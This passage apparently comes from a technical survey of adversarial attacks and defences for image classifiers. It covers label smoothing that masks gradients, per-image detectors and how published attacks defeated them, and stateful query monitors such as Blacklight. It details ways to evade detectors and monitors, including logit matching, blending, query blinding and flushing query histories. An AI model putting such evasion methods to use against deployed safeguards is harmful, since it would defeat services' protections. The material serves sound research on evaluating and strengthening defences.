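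This definition of smoothing differs slightly from Zhang and Wang's because some of the weight α goes back to the correct class. At α = 0.9, the correct class has a target of 0.19 and each wrong class has a target of 0.09. Feature scattering's targets of 0.5 and 0.056 correspond to an α of about 0.56 and a lead of 2.2.

To protect a network, smoothing must change how the logits vary from one image to the next, as well as make them smaller. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional sketch in which smoothing flattens the logit curves and moves the points where they cross further from the image. The sketch shows only what might happen, and their experiments are more persuasive.

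They trained a network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images with α = 0.9 and no adversarial training at all. It had 94.74% clean accuracy and the following accuracy under attack at 8/255:

| Attack | Smoothing only | Mądry's method |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01% | 52.32% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| 18 restarts with varied target classes | 25.02% | 50.34% |
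| 20 restarts from varied outputs | 0.15% | 49.13% |

Feature scattering was a better defence than Mądry's when tested with 20-step PGD. But an attack that chooses starting points at which the network's outputs differ as much as possible fooled the network on nearly every image. Fu and colleagues also found that the network could not withstand adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary network. Its accuracy was higher when PGD took 20 small steps than when it took 10 larger ones covering the same total distance. The extra computation weakened the attack, presumably because small steps got stuck more easily.

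Zhang and Wang had already reported the effect of smoothing in their reply to a reviewer who asked about it. Without smoothing, feature scattering had 35.3% accuracy under PGD, well below the 44.8% of their own version of Mądry's method. Smoothing of 0.1 raised feature scattering's accuracy to 56.2%, 0.5 to 68.4% and 0.7 to 71.2%. No amount of smoothing they tried added more than 2.6 points to the accuracy of Mądry's method. They concluded that feature scattering needed smoothing to work.

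The smoothed network's 36.64% accuracy under AutoAttack is close to the 35.3% measured under PGD without smoothing. This suggests that smoothing added about 30 points of apparent robustness but hardly any real robustness. The comparison is inconclusive because these are different networks and AutoAttack might also lower the 35.3%.

### One-step training

Smoothing seems to do the most harm when combined with a weak training attack. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, built a deliberately bad defence to test this. It adds random noise of up to six times the budget to each image, takes one FGSM step, and clips the result back to the budget. The noise alone determines which edge of the permitted range most pixel values end up on, so the attack is close to random. Under 20-step PGD, the trained network had 0% accuracy without smoothing and about 75% with a smoothing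 of 0.75 and everything else unchanged.

When Naseer and colleagues trained with ten attack steps instead of one, smoothing inflated the PGD result far less. This agrees with Zhang and Wang's figures, in which smoothing barely helped Mądry's seven-step method. In the bilateral paper, smoothing also raised accuracy with one-step training, from 43.4% to 53.3% under 20-step PGD. But perturbed labels also raised a multi-step network's accuracy from 47.6% to 53.2%, so the number of training steps may not fully explain the gains. Naseer and colleagues also cite earlier work in which moderate smoothing improved robustness and too much reduced it.

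They call smoothing the common root cause of the inflated results for feature scattering and a related method that mixes clean and attacked images. Their experiment makes this likely by showing that smoothing and one-step training are enough to fool PGD, but it does not establish how much each contributes in feature scattering. Their short proof that smoothing lowers the gradient of the training loss with respect to every logit does not help, because the claim fails for the correct class. If that class has a probability of 0.9, its gradient is −0.1 with an ordinary label and +0.4 with a smoothing of 0.5.

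Naseer and colleagues also proposed an attack for such cases. It uses a second network, trained in a way that does not mask gradients, to guide changes to the input so that they push the target's outputs in the direction that fools the second network. They report that the attack does about as well as AutoAttack with much less computation. They also note that feature scattering generally passes the usual checks for masking, such as whether iterative attacks beat one-step attacks and whether white-box attacks beat transfer attacks.

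### The shape of the loss

Smoothing alone cannot fully explain the feature scattering results. Cross-entropy APGD reduced the smoothing-only network's accuracy to 6.86%, but left feature scattering at 64.42%. The feature scattering network also classified more than a third of its images correctly under all four attacks. Feature scattering therefore provides some real robustness, and its masking resists cross-entropy attacks better than smoothing alone does.

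A clue to the shape of its loss comes from Croce and Hein, who ran PGD with three fixed step sizes. Each run had 100 steps and five restarts, using cross-entropy. The table gives accuracy in percent, with steps in brightness levels out of 255:

| Method | Step of 0.8 | Step of 2 | Step of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.93 | 44.83 | 46.46 |
| Feature scattering | 67.38 | 66.79 | 57.31 |
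| Adversarial interpolation | 71.69 | 71.42 | 62.52 |
| Sensible training | 59.16 | 58.24 | 51.29 |
| Bilateral training | 69.63 | 69.10 | 61.03 |

With a budget of 8, the permitted range is 16 levels wide, so a step of 16 moves each pixel value to one edge of its range. This is a crude way to climb a smooth loss, and it does slightly worse than small steps on Mądry's network and most others. On the four related defences it does seven to ten points better. Croce and Hein suggest that these defences distort the loss so much that following it carefully is less effective than a partly informed random search.

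The large step also strengthens attacks that use other losses. With the Carlini–Wagner loss, it reduced feature scattering's accuracy to 48.59%, 12 points below the published claim. Zhang and Wang had already used that loss, so changing the step size and restarting more carefully would have exposed much of the problem without a new attack.

The smoothed labels may also explain why cross-entropy works so poorly for attacking these networks. When the correct class has a probability of 0.5 and the nine others have equal probabilities, the gradient of the loss is −0.5 for the correct logit and about 0.056 for each of the others. The attack therefore pushes up all nine wrong logits at once, although raising one far enough would cause a misclassification. On a network with a clear runner-up, most of the push would go to that class. The targeted DLR loss picks one wrong class at a time, which is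 consistent with its success here. This explanation of the difference between the losses is plausible, but nobody has tested it separately, and it does not explain why larger steps help.

There is less reason to blame the absence of labels in the attack. TRADES also ignores labels when it perturbs images, and its claimed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only 3.35 points. Bilateral training uses the label to choose its target class, yet its claimed accuracy fell by 40 points. The effect of matching across the batch is harder to judge. The ablation that favoured it used attacks that overestimated feature scattering's robust accuracy by more than 20 points, so the ranking of the variants is uncertain. Training each variant with and without smoothing and testing them all with AutoAttack would show whether matching adds robustness.

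## Detectors that inspect one input at a time

All the defences described so far try to give an attacked image its correct class. A detector can refuse to answer instead. Rejection is useful if the system has a safe fallback, such as a drone returning to base or an online service blocking the sender. The attacker has to find an image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. The detectors in this section judge each image on its own, unlike monitors that look for series of similar queries.

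### Three designs

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) sort detectors into three groups. In one, a network learns to recognise attacks. Its developers attack the training images, label the results "adversarial" and train the network on both the original and the attacked images. The detector may be an extra class in the main classifier, a separate network that takes the image as input, or a small network that takes the main network's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to the logits. Training requires many attacked images, and the detector may learn to recognise only the attacks used to make them.

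Other detectors measure what harmless images have in common and flag images that differ. Some use principal component analysis (PCA), which describes each image as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the training images. They treat an image as suspicious if it relies heavily on the patterns that vary least. Others use kernel density estimation to measure how close an image's activations are to those of training images in the predicted class.

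The third group compares several predictions for the same image. The detector alters the image slightly, or randomly switches off parts of the network, and runs the classifier again. If the predictions disagree, it rejects the image. This assumes that a small disturbance undoes adversarial changes but leaves the prediction for an ordinary photograph unchanged.

### Feature squeezing step by step

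Feature squeezing belongs to the third group. The best version that Xu and colleagues found for CIFAR-10 makes three simplified copies of the image.

For one copy, the detector reduces the 256 brightness levels to 32 by multiplying each value by 31, rounding, and dividing by 31. A value of 0.52 becomes 16.12, then 16, then 0.516. For another copy, it replaces each value with the median of a 2 × 2 window, taking the larger of the two middle values. If the window holds 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.98, the result is 0.52, so the isolated bright value disappears. For the last copy, it searches the area around each small patch for similar patches and averages them, which removes noise but keeps edges.

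The classifier then runs on the original and on each copy. The score for a copy is the sum of the absolute differences between its class probabilities and the original's, so it lies between 0 and 2. The detector rejects the image if the highest of the three scores is above a threshold, here 1.1402.

Suppose a three-class classifier gives an attacked image probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, and gives its smoothed copy 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The score is 0.75 + 0.75 + 0 = 1.5, so the detector rejects the image. Smoothing a harmless image might change its probabilities from 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 to 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08, which gives a score of 0.2.

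Xu and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless images only, so that at most 5% of them exceeded it. They then tested the detector on other images, using up to eleven attacks that ignored the detector:

| Images | Successful attacks detected | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 85.94% | 8.33% |

The averages don't show how much detection varied by attack. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 98% to 100% of the examples made with Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. It caught only 21% of those made with FGSM and 55% of those made with a repeated version of FGSM. Xu and colleagues suspected that squeezing removes only small perturbations well. If so, an attacker could evade the detector by changing the image more than is needed to fool the classifier.

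### Why false alarms matter

Even a 5% false-positive rate would produce 50,000 false alarms at a service that receives a million harmless images. If the service also received 100 attacks and the detector caught 85 of them, only about one alarm in 590 would be real. Nobody could check all the alarms by hand, and rejecting flagged images automatically would turn away 50,000 harmless images from ordinary users.

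A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. When Xu and colleagues set their CIFAR-10 detector to flag 1.28% of harmless images, it caught 61.9% of successful attacks instead of 84.5%. That setting would still raise 12,800 false alarms per million harmless images, and they estimated these rates from at most about a thousand such images.

A single accuracy figure hides this trade-off. Suppose a detector accepts 90% of harmless images and catches 59% of attacks. On an even mix of the two, its accuracy is 74.5%, yet it misses 41% of attacks and would raise 100,000 false alarms per million harmless images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner asked researchers to report both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, and at least the share of attacks detected when 1% of harmless images are flagged.

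### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

Carlini and Wagner made this request after testing ten detectors from seven recent papers. They considered three attackers. The first doesn't know about the detector and attacks only the classifier. The second knows everything about the detector, including its weights. The third knows the detector's design and how the defender trained it, but has to train a copy on different data and hope that attacks on the copy also work on the original.

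For the fully aware attacker, they merged the classifier and detector into one network with an extra class called "adversarial". If D is the detector's logit, which is positive when it flags an image, the extra class has the logit

(D + 1) × the classifier's highest logit.

If the classifier's logits are 4, 2 and 1 and D is 0.5, the extra logit is 6, so the merged network outputs "adversarial". If D is −0.5, the extra logit is 2 and the network outputs the first class. An attack that makes this network output a particular wrong class therefore also evades the detector.

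Their attack looks for the smallest change that produces the chosen class, so they measured how much larger the detector forced the change to be. The table gives the average ℓ2 length of the change, with and without the detector:

| Detector | Images | Unaware attacker | Change without detector | Change with detector, fully aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class in the classifier | Digits | 98.5% detected | 2.05 | 2.26 |
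| Separate network | Digits | 98% detected | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network reading activations | CIFAR-10 | 81% detected, 28% false positives | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Density of activations | Digits | Detected, no rate given | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Random switching-off | Digits | 75% detected | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Random switching-off | CIFAR-10 | 95% detected | About 0.2 | 1.1 |

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their papers reported, even against the unaware attacker, because those papers had tested them on weaker attacks. The network that takes activations as input had caught 99% of attacks made with FGSM and another simple method. A detector that applied PCA to activations in several stages flagged 92% of harmless digits and 98% of harmless CIFAR-10 images.

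Against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence, five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two added a substantial amount but only on simple images. Attackers with partial knowledge did nearly as well. With the extra-class detector, attacks built on a copy also worked on the original 98% of the time, with an average change of 5.3, compared with 5.1 when there was no detector.

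Some detectors relied on a quirk of the test images. PCA clearly separated attacked digits from normal ones, but only because the digits sit inside a black border. Attacks made the border pixels slightly brighter, and the least variable components consist almost entirely of those pixels. An attacker could evade the detector by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the difference disappeared. The density method also failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of attacked images had a higher density than the originals and so scored as more normal.

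Random switching-off held up best. It appeared to work against the first fully aware attack, which used the merged network, because it still detected 60% of attacked images. Carlini and Wagner then changed the loss so that the image had to fool many random versions of the network at once, and 98% of the attacks succeeded.

They considered this the only detector they had not completely broken. An average change of 1.1 on CIFAR-10 is invisible, but it is more than twice the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so a test at that budget could have shown real protection. However, their attacks aimed at particular wrong classes, and an attacker who accepts any wrong answer usually needs a smaller change.

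### Combining weak detectors

If each detector misses different attacks, several together might catch nearly all of them. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea on feature squeezing and two other combinations.

The attack on feature squeezing was run on the original image and its smoothed copy together. It left colour reduction out of the gradient calculation because rounding has no useful slope, but included it when checking whether the detector accepted the result. Restarting from random points eventually produced images that passed, and the attack succeeded on every digit and CIFAR-10 image tried. On CIFAR-10, the average change was 0.601, compared with 0.214 for an undefended classifier. The attacked images had an average detection score of 0.168, lower than the 0.225 of the unaltered images.

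Combining the squeezers did not help much. On digits, the average change the attack made to an image rose from 3.86 with colour reduction alone to 4.76 with both squeezers. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.945 to 0.601, probably because the attack on colour reduction alone had not found the smallest changes, since an image that passes the combined detector usually fools the colour-reduced classifier too.

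Xu and colleagues replied by running the attack on their own digit classifier, with a much stricter threshold. The attack succeeded on 68% of images instead of 100%. They also objected that the attack could change pixels without limit. When they clipped the changes to 0.3 per pixel, the usual limit for digits, its success rate fell to 1%.

The objection to unlimited changes is fair, but clipping is a weak test of the detector at a fixed limit. The attack had searched for a change with a small ℓ2 norm, which it can achieve by altering a few pixels a lot, and clipping removes the large changes it relied on. An attack designed for the 0.3 limit would have spread the change over more pixels.

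Choosing the rounding cutoff at random lowered the success rate of the unclipped attack from 68% to 17%. Attacking three cutoffs at once raised it to 46.5%, although many of the resulting images looked suspicious.

*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) further examined the weakness to larger changes. It strengthened two existing attacks, allowing one to change the input more and tuning the other to produce more confident wrong answers. Both adjustments helped the attacks get past the combined detector on digits and CIFAR-10 with little visible distortion.

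He and colleagues also combined three of the detectors from the ten-detector study and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. On CIFAR-10, the average change needed to fool the classifier and all three detectors was 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the classifier alone. To find out why the combination added so little, they attacked each detector separately and checked how often the results fooled the others:

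| Attack designed against | Fools separate network | Fools network reading activations | Fools density check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Network reading activations | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density check | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The density check added almost nothing to either of the others. The two networks overlapped less, but an attacker who knows about all three can target them together, as He and colleagues did. Their third combination was a group of classifiers, most trained on only some of the classes. On digits, the attacker had to change the image by 81% more to fool the group, but the attack still succeeded every time.

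### Two detectors that had passed adaptive tests

By 2019, researchers who proposed a detector usually tried to attack it themselves. Tramèr and colleagues broke two such detectors in their 2020 study of thirteen defences.

*The Odds are Odd*, by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, measures the gap between the predicted class's logit and each of the others. It then adds random noise to the image many times and averages the gap. If the gap shrinks too much, the detector rejects the image. These made-up numbers show why it catches ordinary attacks:

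| Image | Gap | Average gap with noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Attack that makes the smallest change | 0.2 | −4 | 4.2 |
| PGD | 30 | 18 | 12 |

An attack that makes the smallest possible change moves the input just across the decision boundary, where noise easily reverses the model's prediction. PGD moves the input much further past the boundary and makes the model abnormally confident, and noise lowers that confidence.

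The detector's original evaluation also included an attack that combined PGD with EOT, the averaging method for random defences. The averaging was appropriate and made the wrong answer more stable under noise. However, PGD still maximised the gap, which was the wrong objective because it kept the image abnormal.

Tramèr and colleagues instead made the attacked image resemble a harmless one to the detector. They picked a normal image xₜ from another class, recorded its logits z(xₜ), and used PGD to minimise

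‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖².

If a normal dog photograph has logits of 1, 7 and 2, logit matching changes a cat photograph until its logits are close to those values. The classifier then labels it "dog" with ordinary confidence. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the detector's claimed detection rate was 71.4%. Logit matching lowered it to 17%, and averaging the matching loss over the noise lowered it to 0%, below the rate for harmless images. The classifier got every attacked image wrong, so the system's robust accuracy was 0%.

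Logit matching is much harder on an adversarially trained classifier, whose logits respond less to small changes. Tramèr and colleagues left open how well the detector would work with such a classifier.

The other detector, from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* by Hu and colleagues, makes two checks. The model's prediction must stay stable when the detector adds noise to the image, and a further attack on the image must change the prediction within a certain number of steps. An image close to the decision boundary fails the noise check, while one that the model classifies with unusual confidence fails the step check. Harmless images usually pass both.

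The detector's inventors tested it with an attack that summed four losses: one for a wrong answer, one for stability under noise and two for the step check. They did not adjust the weights of the last three, so the loss for a wrong answer may have outweighed them. Their version of PGD also left out the sign operation, so it took tiny steps wherever the gradient was small. At a budget of 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and more than 32% with the Carlini–Wagner loss, a gap that suggested this error. The detector used the same faulty PGD to count steps, so the error probably weakened the defence as well as the test.

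A harmless image passes both checks, so matching its features should in principle defeat this detector too. Tramèr and colleagues suggested this but chose a simpler attack. They first made a confident adversarial example x′ and then blended it with the original image x:

blend = α · x′ + (1 − α) · x

With α = 1, the image passes the noise check but is too far from the boundary. As α falls, the image moves towards the boundary, and it often passes both checks at some point before the classifier's answer changes back. The attack uses binary search to look for that point and starts again with a new x′ if the search fails. Every blend stays within the budget because it lies between two images that do. The attack lowered the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with no detections on either dataset.

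### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that any robust detector can be used to build a classifier that is equally robust at half the distance. This is a more general reason to doubt detectors than the failures above, which might only mean that nobody has found the right one yet.

Call a detector robust on an image at distance ε if it classifies the unaltered image correctly and, for every version within ε, either gives the correct class or rejects it. Take ε = 8/255, and suppose an attacker has changed the image by at most 4/255. The new classifier works as follows:

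1. Run the detector. If it accepts the image, give the class it predicts.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within 4/255 of it for an image that the detector accepts, and give that image's class.

The search always succeeds, because the original image is within 4/255 of the attacked one and the detector accepts it. If the search finds a different image, that image is also within 4/255 of the attacked one, and so within 8/255 of the original. Any image the detector accepts within that distance gets the right class, so the answer is correct. For the same reason, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

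Searching for an accepted image near a rejected one can be a very hard optimisation problem, so the proof does not produce a practical classifier or rule out a detector that is both fast and robust. Tramèr argued that such a detector would still be surprising, because the construction needs no extra training data and the evidence in 2021 suggested that a lack of data limited robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power did.

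That part of the argument is weaker now, because the scaling results of Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that computing power can make up for some missing data. But they used that power for training, while Tramèr's classifier needs it for each prediction, and nobody has shown that extra computation at prediction time would help as much.

The theorem also provides a quick check on published claims. Tramèr took 14 detectors and compared their claimed robust accuracy, counting correct rejections as successes, with that of the best classifiers at half the budget. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier far better than any that existed. Some examples:

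| Images and detector's budget | Claimed for the detector | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, ℓ2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 (*The Odds are Odd*) | 66% | 79% |

Where a paper gave only separate error rates, he subtracted them all from 100%. The CIFAR-10 detector with a budget of 4.0 misclassified 5% of normal images, missed 19% of attacks and flagged 20% of harmless images, which leaves 56%. This is a cautious estimate because some images may count towards more than one error rate.

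The last row shows that a claim can pass this check and still be false. The claim for *The Odds are Odd* was entirely plausible by this standard, but logit matching reduced its detection rate to zero. An implausible claim is still a reason to look for a stronger attack.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at 4/255 can serve as a detector at 8/255 by rejecting any image that has a differently classified image within 4/255. If it accepts an attacked image, the point halfway between that image and the original must have the same class as both, so the classification is correct. However, this detector also rejects harmless images on which the classifier is not robust.

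Defences with mathematical guarantees fit this relationship closely. On CIFAR-10, the best classifier of this kind had 39% guaranteed accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A separately developed detector had 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. The option to reject inputs seems to have roughly doubled the perturbation size at which these methods could guarantee a similar accuracy. The proof of the relationship does not extend to stickers and other patches, because their size is not a distance in the required sense.

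### Detectors from 2026

Recent papers on detectors usually include an attack that targets the detector as well as the classifier. *USAD* (2026) uses a statistical test that compares a group of images with clean ones. Its white-box attack, run on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, uses PGD to maximise

the sum of the classifier's losses − the detection statistic.

The attacker is rewarded for wrong answers and penalised for looking unusual. This is a much better test than one that ignores the detector, but its strength depends on the balance between the two terms. The formula adds one loss per image but subtracts the statistic only once per group. If the statistic is an average over the group, each image has less influence on it as the group grows, and the classifier's loss may determine nearly every step. Cross-entropy can also produce the abnormal confidence that *The Odds are Odd* used to detect PGD.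 Testing several weights for the statistic, and a loss that stops growing once the classifier is wrong, would show whether either problem affects the result.

A detector that reads activations may no longer fit if the operator replaces the classifier, because the new network's activations may differ in number and distribution. *GraphRectify* (2026) transfers the detector to the new network using a graph-based model of its activations. The final test uses attacks that try to fool the classifier and evade the detector together. Attacks designed against the old system might also work on the new one. This should be tested separately, because attacks transferred in 18% to 96% of cases between the three quite different detectors that He and colleagues combined.

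*Learning to Verify* (2026) trains a verifier whose decision to reject an image depends on the classifier's predicted class. It splits the training images into four parts of 20%, 50%, 15% and 15%. Separate data matters for any detector because setting the threshold on images it was trained on can make the false-positive rate look too low. The paper recommends that evaluators attack each detector directly, check that the changes stay within the budget, and report how often the attacks fool the classifier. Without that last figure, a detector can get credit for stopping attacks that would have failed anyway.

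Tramèr's check also applies to new detectors if their developers report robust accuracy with rejection at a stated false-positive rate. The best classifier on RobustBench has 75.28% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A detector with a claimed 85% at 16/255 would therefore imply that a classifier exists with 85% at 8/255, almost ten points above the record, though it might be too slow to run.

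## Prediction similarity and other checks on the history of queries

A stateful defence stores past queries and looks for signs that a sender is searching for an adversarial example, rather than judging each image on its own. An attacker who has no copy of the model has to build the example by querying it, which leaves a conspicuous series of hundreds or thousands of slightly altered copies of one image.

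The copies have to be similar because these attacks measure how the model responds to very small changes. If brightening certain pixels by 0.001 raises a wrong class's score from 0.200 to 0.203, the slope in that direction is about 3. NES, an attack that estimates the gradient from scores, averages many such measurements, takes a step and measures again. Larger changes would make the estimate less accurate, because the slope varies from place to place. Attacks that use only labels usually move in small steps too.

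In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran six query attacks on undefended models. Depending on the attack, the average number of queries per success ranged from 167 to 2,620 on CIFAR-10 and from 346 to 15,425 on ImageNet. These attacks send very similar images, which ordinary users rarely do. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found that consecutive attack images on ImageNet were 20 to 380 times closer together than randomly chosen pairs of photographs.

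### Prediction similarity

Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Examples for Dynamic Risk Assessment*, proposed prediction similarity to protect a network that looks for breast cancer in images of tissue. They left the network unchanged and added an outside layer that stores six items for each query:

- the user
- the image
- the predicted class and its probability
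- the smallest distance to any earlier image
- a prediction alarm, which counts how often the probability of the class has fallen
- a distance alarm, which counts the earlier images that are closer than a threshold

Suppose an attacker starts with an image that the network labels as cancer with a probability of 0.97, then sends three altered copies that score 0.96, 0.94 and 0.91. Both alarm counts rise to 3. If a user sends unrelated images, the probabilities may also fall, but the distance alarm count stays near zero.

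The layer compares images using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how well two images match in brightness, contrast and pattern. For two small windows x and y,

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

where μ is the average pixel value, σ² is the variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two windows, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. Take a window with an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10. With the usual constants, a noisy copy with an average of 0.52, the same standard deviation and a covariance of 0.0098 scores about 0.98. An unrelated window with an average of 0.30, a standard deviation of 0.20 and a covariance of 0.002 scores about 0.08.

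When a query looks suspicious, the layer returns another class. The attacker then believes the search has succeeded and stops with an image that the network itself still classifies correctly. This helps if the attacker plans to use the image elsewhere, for example on an unmonitored copy of the network. But if the service acts on the answer it returns, the false reply causes the error the attacker wanted. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) object to random replies in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* because sending the same image twice could produce a wrong answer without any perturbation. The tissue classifier has only two classes, so replacing a correct answer always produces a wrong one.

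The same group compared prediction similarity with other defences in *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues, 2024). Their version of adversarial training retrained part of the network on stored attacks, and the autoencoders tried to remove noise from the image or from the network's activations:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Ready-made adversarial examples stopped | New adversarial examples |
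|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | – | – |
| Retraining on stored attacks | 84.3% | 90% | Still easy to make |
| Autoencoder on activations | 82.4% | 60.4% | Some have visible changes |
| Autoencoder on the image | 70.0% | 70.5% | Some have visible changes |
| Prediction similarity | 85.1% | 0% | 99.5% of attempts detected |

The 99.5% comes from tests with FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM in small steps. All three need the gradient with respect to the pixels, which a service that returns only classes and probabilities doesn't provide. An attacker with a copy of the network can compute the gradient, but would run every step offline and send the service only the finished image. The monitor stopped none of these ready-made examples. The test therefore shows that the monitor recognises a run of similar images if it receives one. The test included no attack that works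 through queries alone, such as Square Attack, and no attacker who spaced out the queries to avoid the alarms.

Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues attribute the unchanged clean accuracy to the layer running in parallel and taking no part in the prediction. This explanation holds only if the layer just raises alarms. If it also replaces answers, every false alarm on a correctly classified image becomes an error, so clean accuracy depends on the false-positive rate, which the 2020 paper doesn't report. The paper does warn that suitable thresholds are hard to choose and can change with the images, the attack and the similarity measure.

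### A price in accounts

Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues believed that prediction similarity was new as a defence, but Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, had already built a monitor on the same principle. They decided against comparing pixels directly, because a slight shift or rotation changes the pixel distance a great deal. Instead they trained an encoder, a network that turns each CIFAR-10 image into 256 numbers. Its training loss uses an image i with an altered copy p, and two different images j and n:

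‖eᵢ − eₚ‖² + max(0, 10 − ‖eⱼ − eₙ‖²)

Here e is the encoder's output. The first term pulls copies of the same image together, and the second pushes different images apart until their squared distance reaches 10.

For each new query, the monitor finds the 50 nearest earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the monitor flags the query, and the service can close the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training images would trigger a flag if they arrived in random order. Using fewer neighbours would have allowed faster detection, but keeping the flag rate at 0.1% would then have required a lower threshold, which is easier to evade.

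They also attacked their own monitor with a method they called query blinding. The attacker sends a noticeably altered version of each query, for example a brighter one, and assumes that the classifier would give the original the same answer. In the strongest version, a network learns to make images look as different as possible without changing their classification. A further attack trained a substitute model on widely spaced queries. The table gives the number of flags, and so of lost accounts, for each successful attack:

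| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Accounts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary-following attack | 100% | 14,700 | 288 |
| NES, blinding by brightness | 55% | 13,500 | 264 |
| NES, learned blinding | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Boundary-following, learned blinding | 61% | 34,200 | 240 |
| Substitute model | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

The two unmodified attacks lost an account about every 51 queries, which is almost as fast as the design allows. Learned blinding raised this to about 138 queries. The encoder improved detection, since the same attack would have lost only 12 accounts to a monitor that compared pixels directly.

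This monitor makes attacks more expensive but doesn't prevent them. An attacker may struggle to open 97 accounts if each one needs a valid credit card or phone number. The attacker could instead keep a single account and send unrelated images to push the suspicious ones out of the account's history. With a history of 10,000 queries, Chen and colleagues estimated that one adversarial example would cost about $1,500 this way, compared with about $20 on an undefended service.

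### One store for all users

Li, Shan and colleagues assumed that fake accounts cost an attacker almost nothing. Their defence, Blacklight, therefore compares each query with those of all users, and rejects suspicious queries instead of closing accounts. If it rejects a harmless query by mistake, the user loses one answer but keeps the account.

Searching everyone's history has to be fast, so Blacklight reduces each image to a short fingerprint. It sorts the pixel values into bins 50 brightness levels wide and writes the image out as one row. It then slides a window of 20 values along the row, one value at a time, which gives 3,053 windows for a CIFAR-10 image. It applies a hash function to each window together with a secret random value, called a salt, to produce a random-looking number that is hard to reverse. The fingerprint is the 50 highest-ranked hashes, and Blacklight rejects a query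 whose fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with that of any earlier query.

A rough calculation shows that Blacklight recognises queries only when they are much closer together than the perturbation budget requires. If noise moves a typical pixel value by 0.2 levels, about 0.4% of the values change bins, about 92% of the windows stay the same, and the two fingerprints share about 46 of 50 hashes. If noise moves a typical value by 4 levels, which is still within the usual budget of 8, about 8% of the values change bins, only about 19% of the windows stay the same, and the fingerprints share nine or ten hashes.

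On CIFAR-10, Blacklight flagged 96% to 99.6% of the queries in four attacks and 68.8% in a slower boundary-following attack. No attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The 2019 monitor flagged less than 2% of the queries because it clears its history after each detection and then needs about 50 more queries before it can flag another attack. Attackers who moved to a new account succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. The two papers thus disagree mainly about how expensive it is for an attacker to get a new account.

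Blacklight periodically resets its record of past queries to save space, for example once a day. An attacker could stop after every rejection and wait for the next reset, but even the fastest attack tested would have taken about three years this way.

PIHA, a later defence, also has a shared store and rejects queries, but its hash follows the appearance of the image more closely. It blurs the image, converts its colours and records how blocks of 7 × 7 pixels differ from their neighbours. IIoT-SDA applies a learned encoder to malware files arranged as a grid of numbers. The five designs compare as follows:

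| Defence | What it stores | Comparison | History | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction similarity | The image | All earlier images | All earlier queries | Returns another class |
| Chen and colleagues | 256 learned numbers | 50 nearest | One account | Closes the account |
| Blacklight | 50 hashes | Nearest one | All users | Rejects the query |
| PIHA | Hash of the image's appearance | Nearest one | All users | Rejects the query |
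| IIoT-SDA | Learned numbers | 11 nearest | One account | Rejects the query |

### What a rejection reveals

Rejecting queries made extra accounts useless but gave attackers new information, because the sender of a rejected query learns that it was too similar to an earlier one. Chen and colleagues had considered this leak in their own design. They judged it harmless because each test would take about 50 queries and might lose the attacker an account, but a test against Blacklight or PIHA takes one query.

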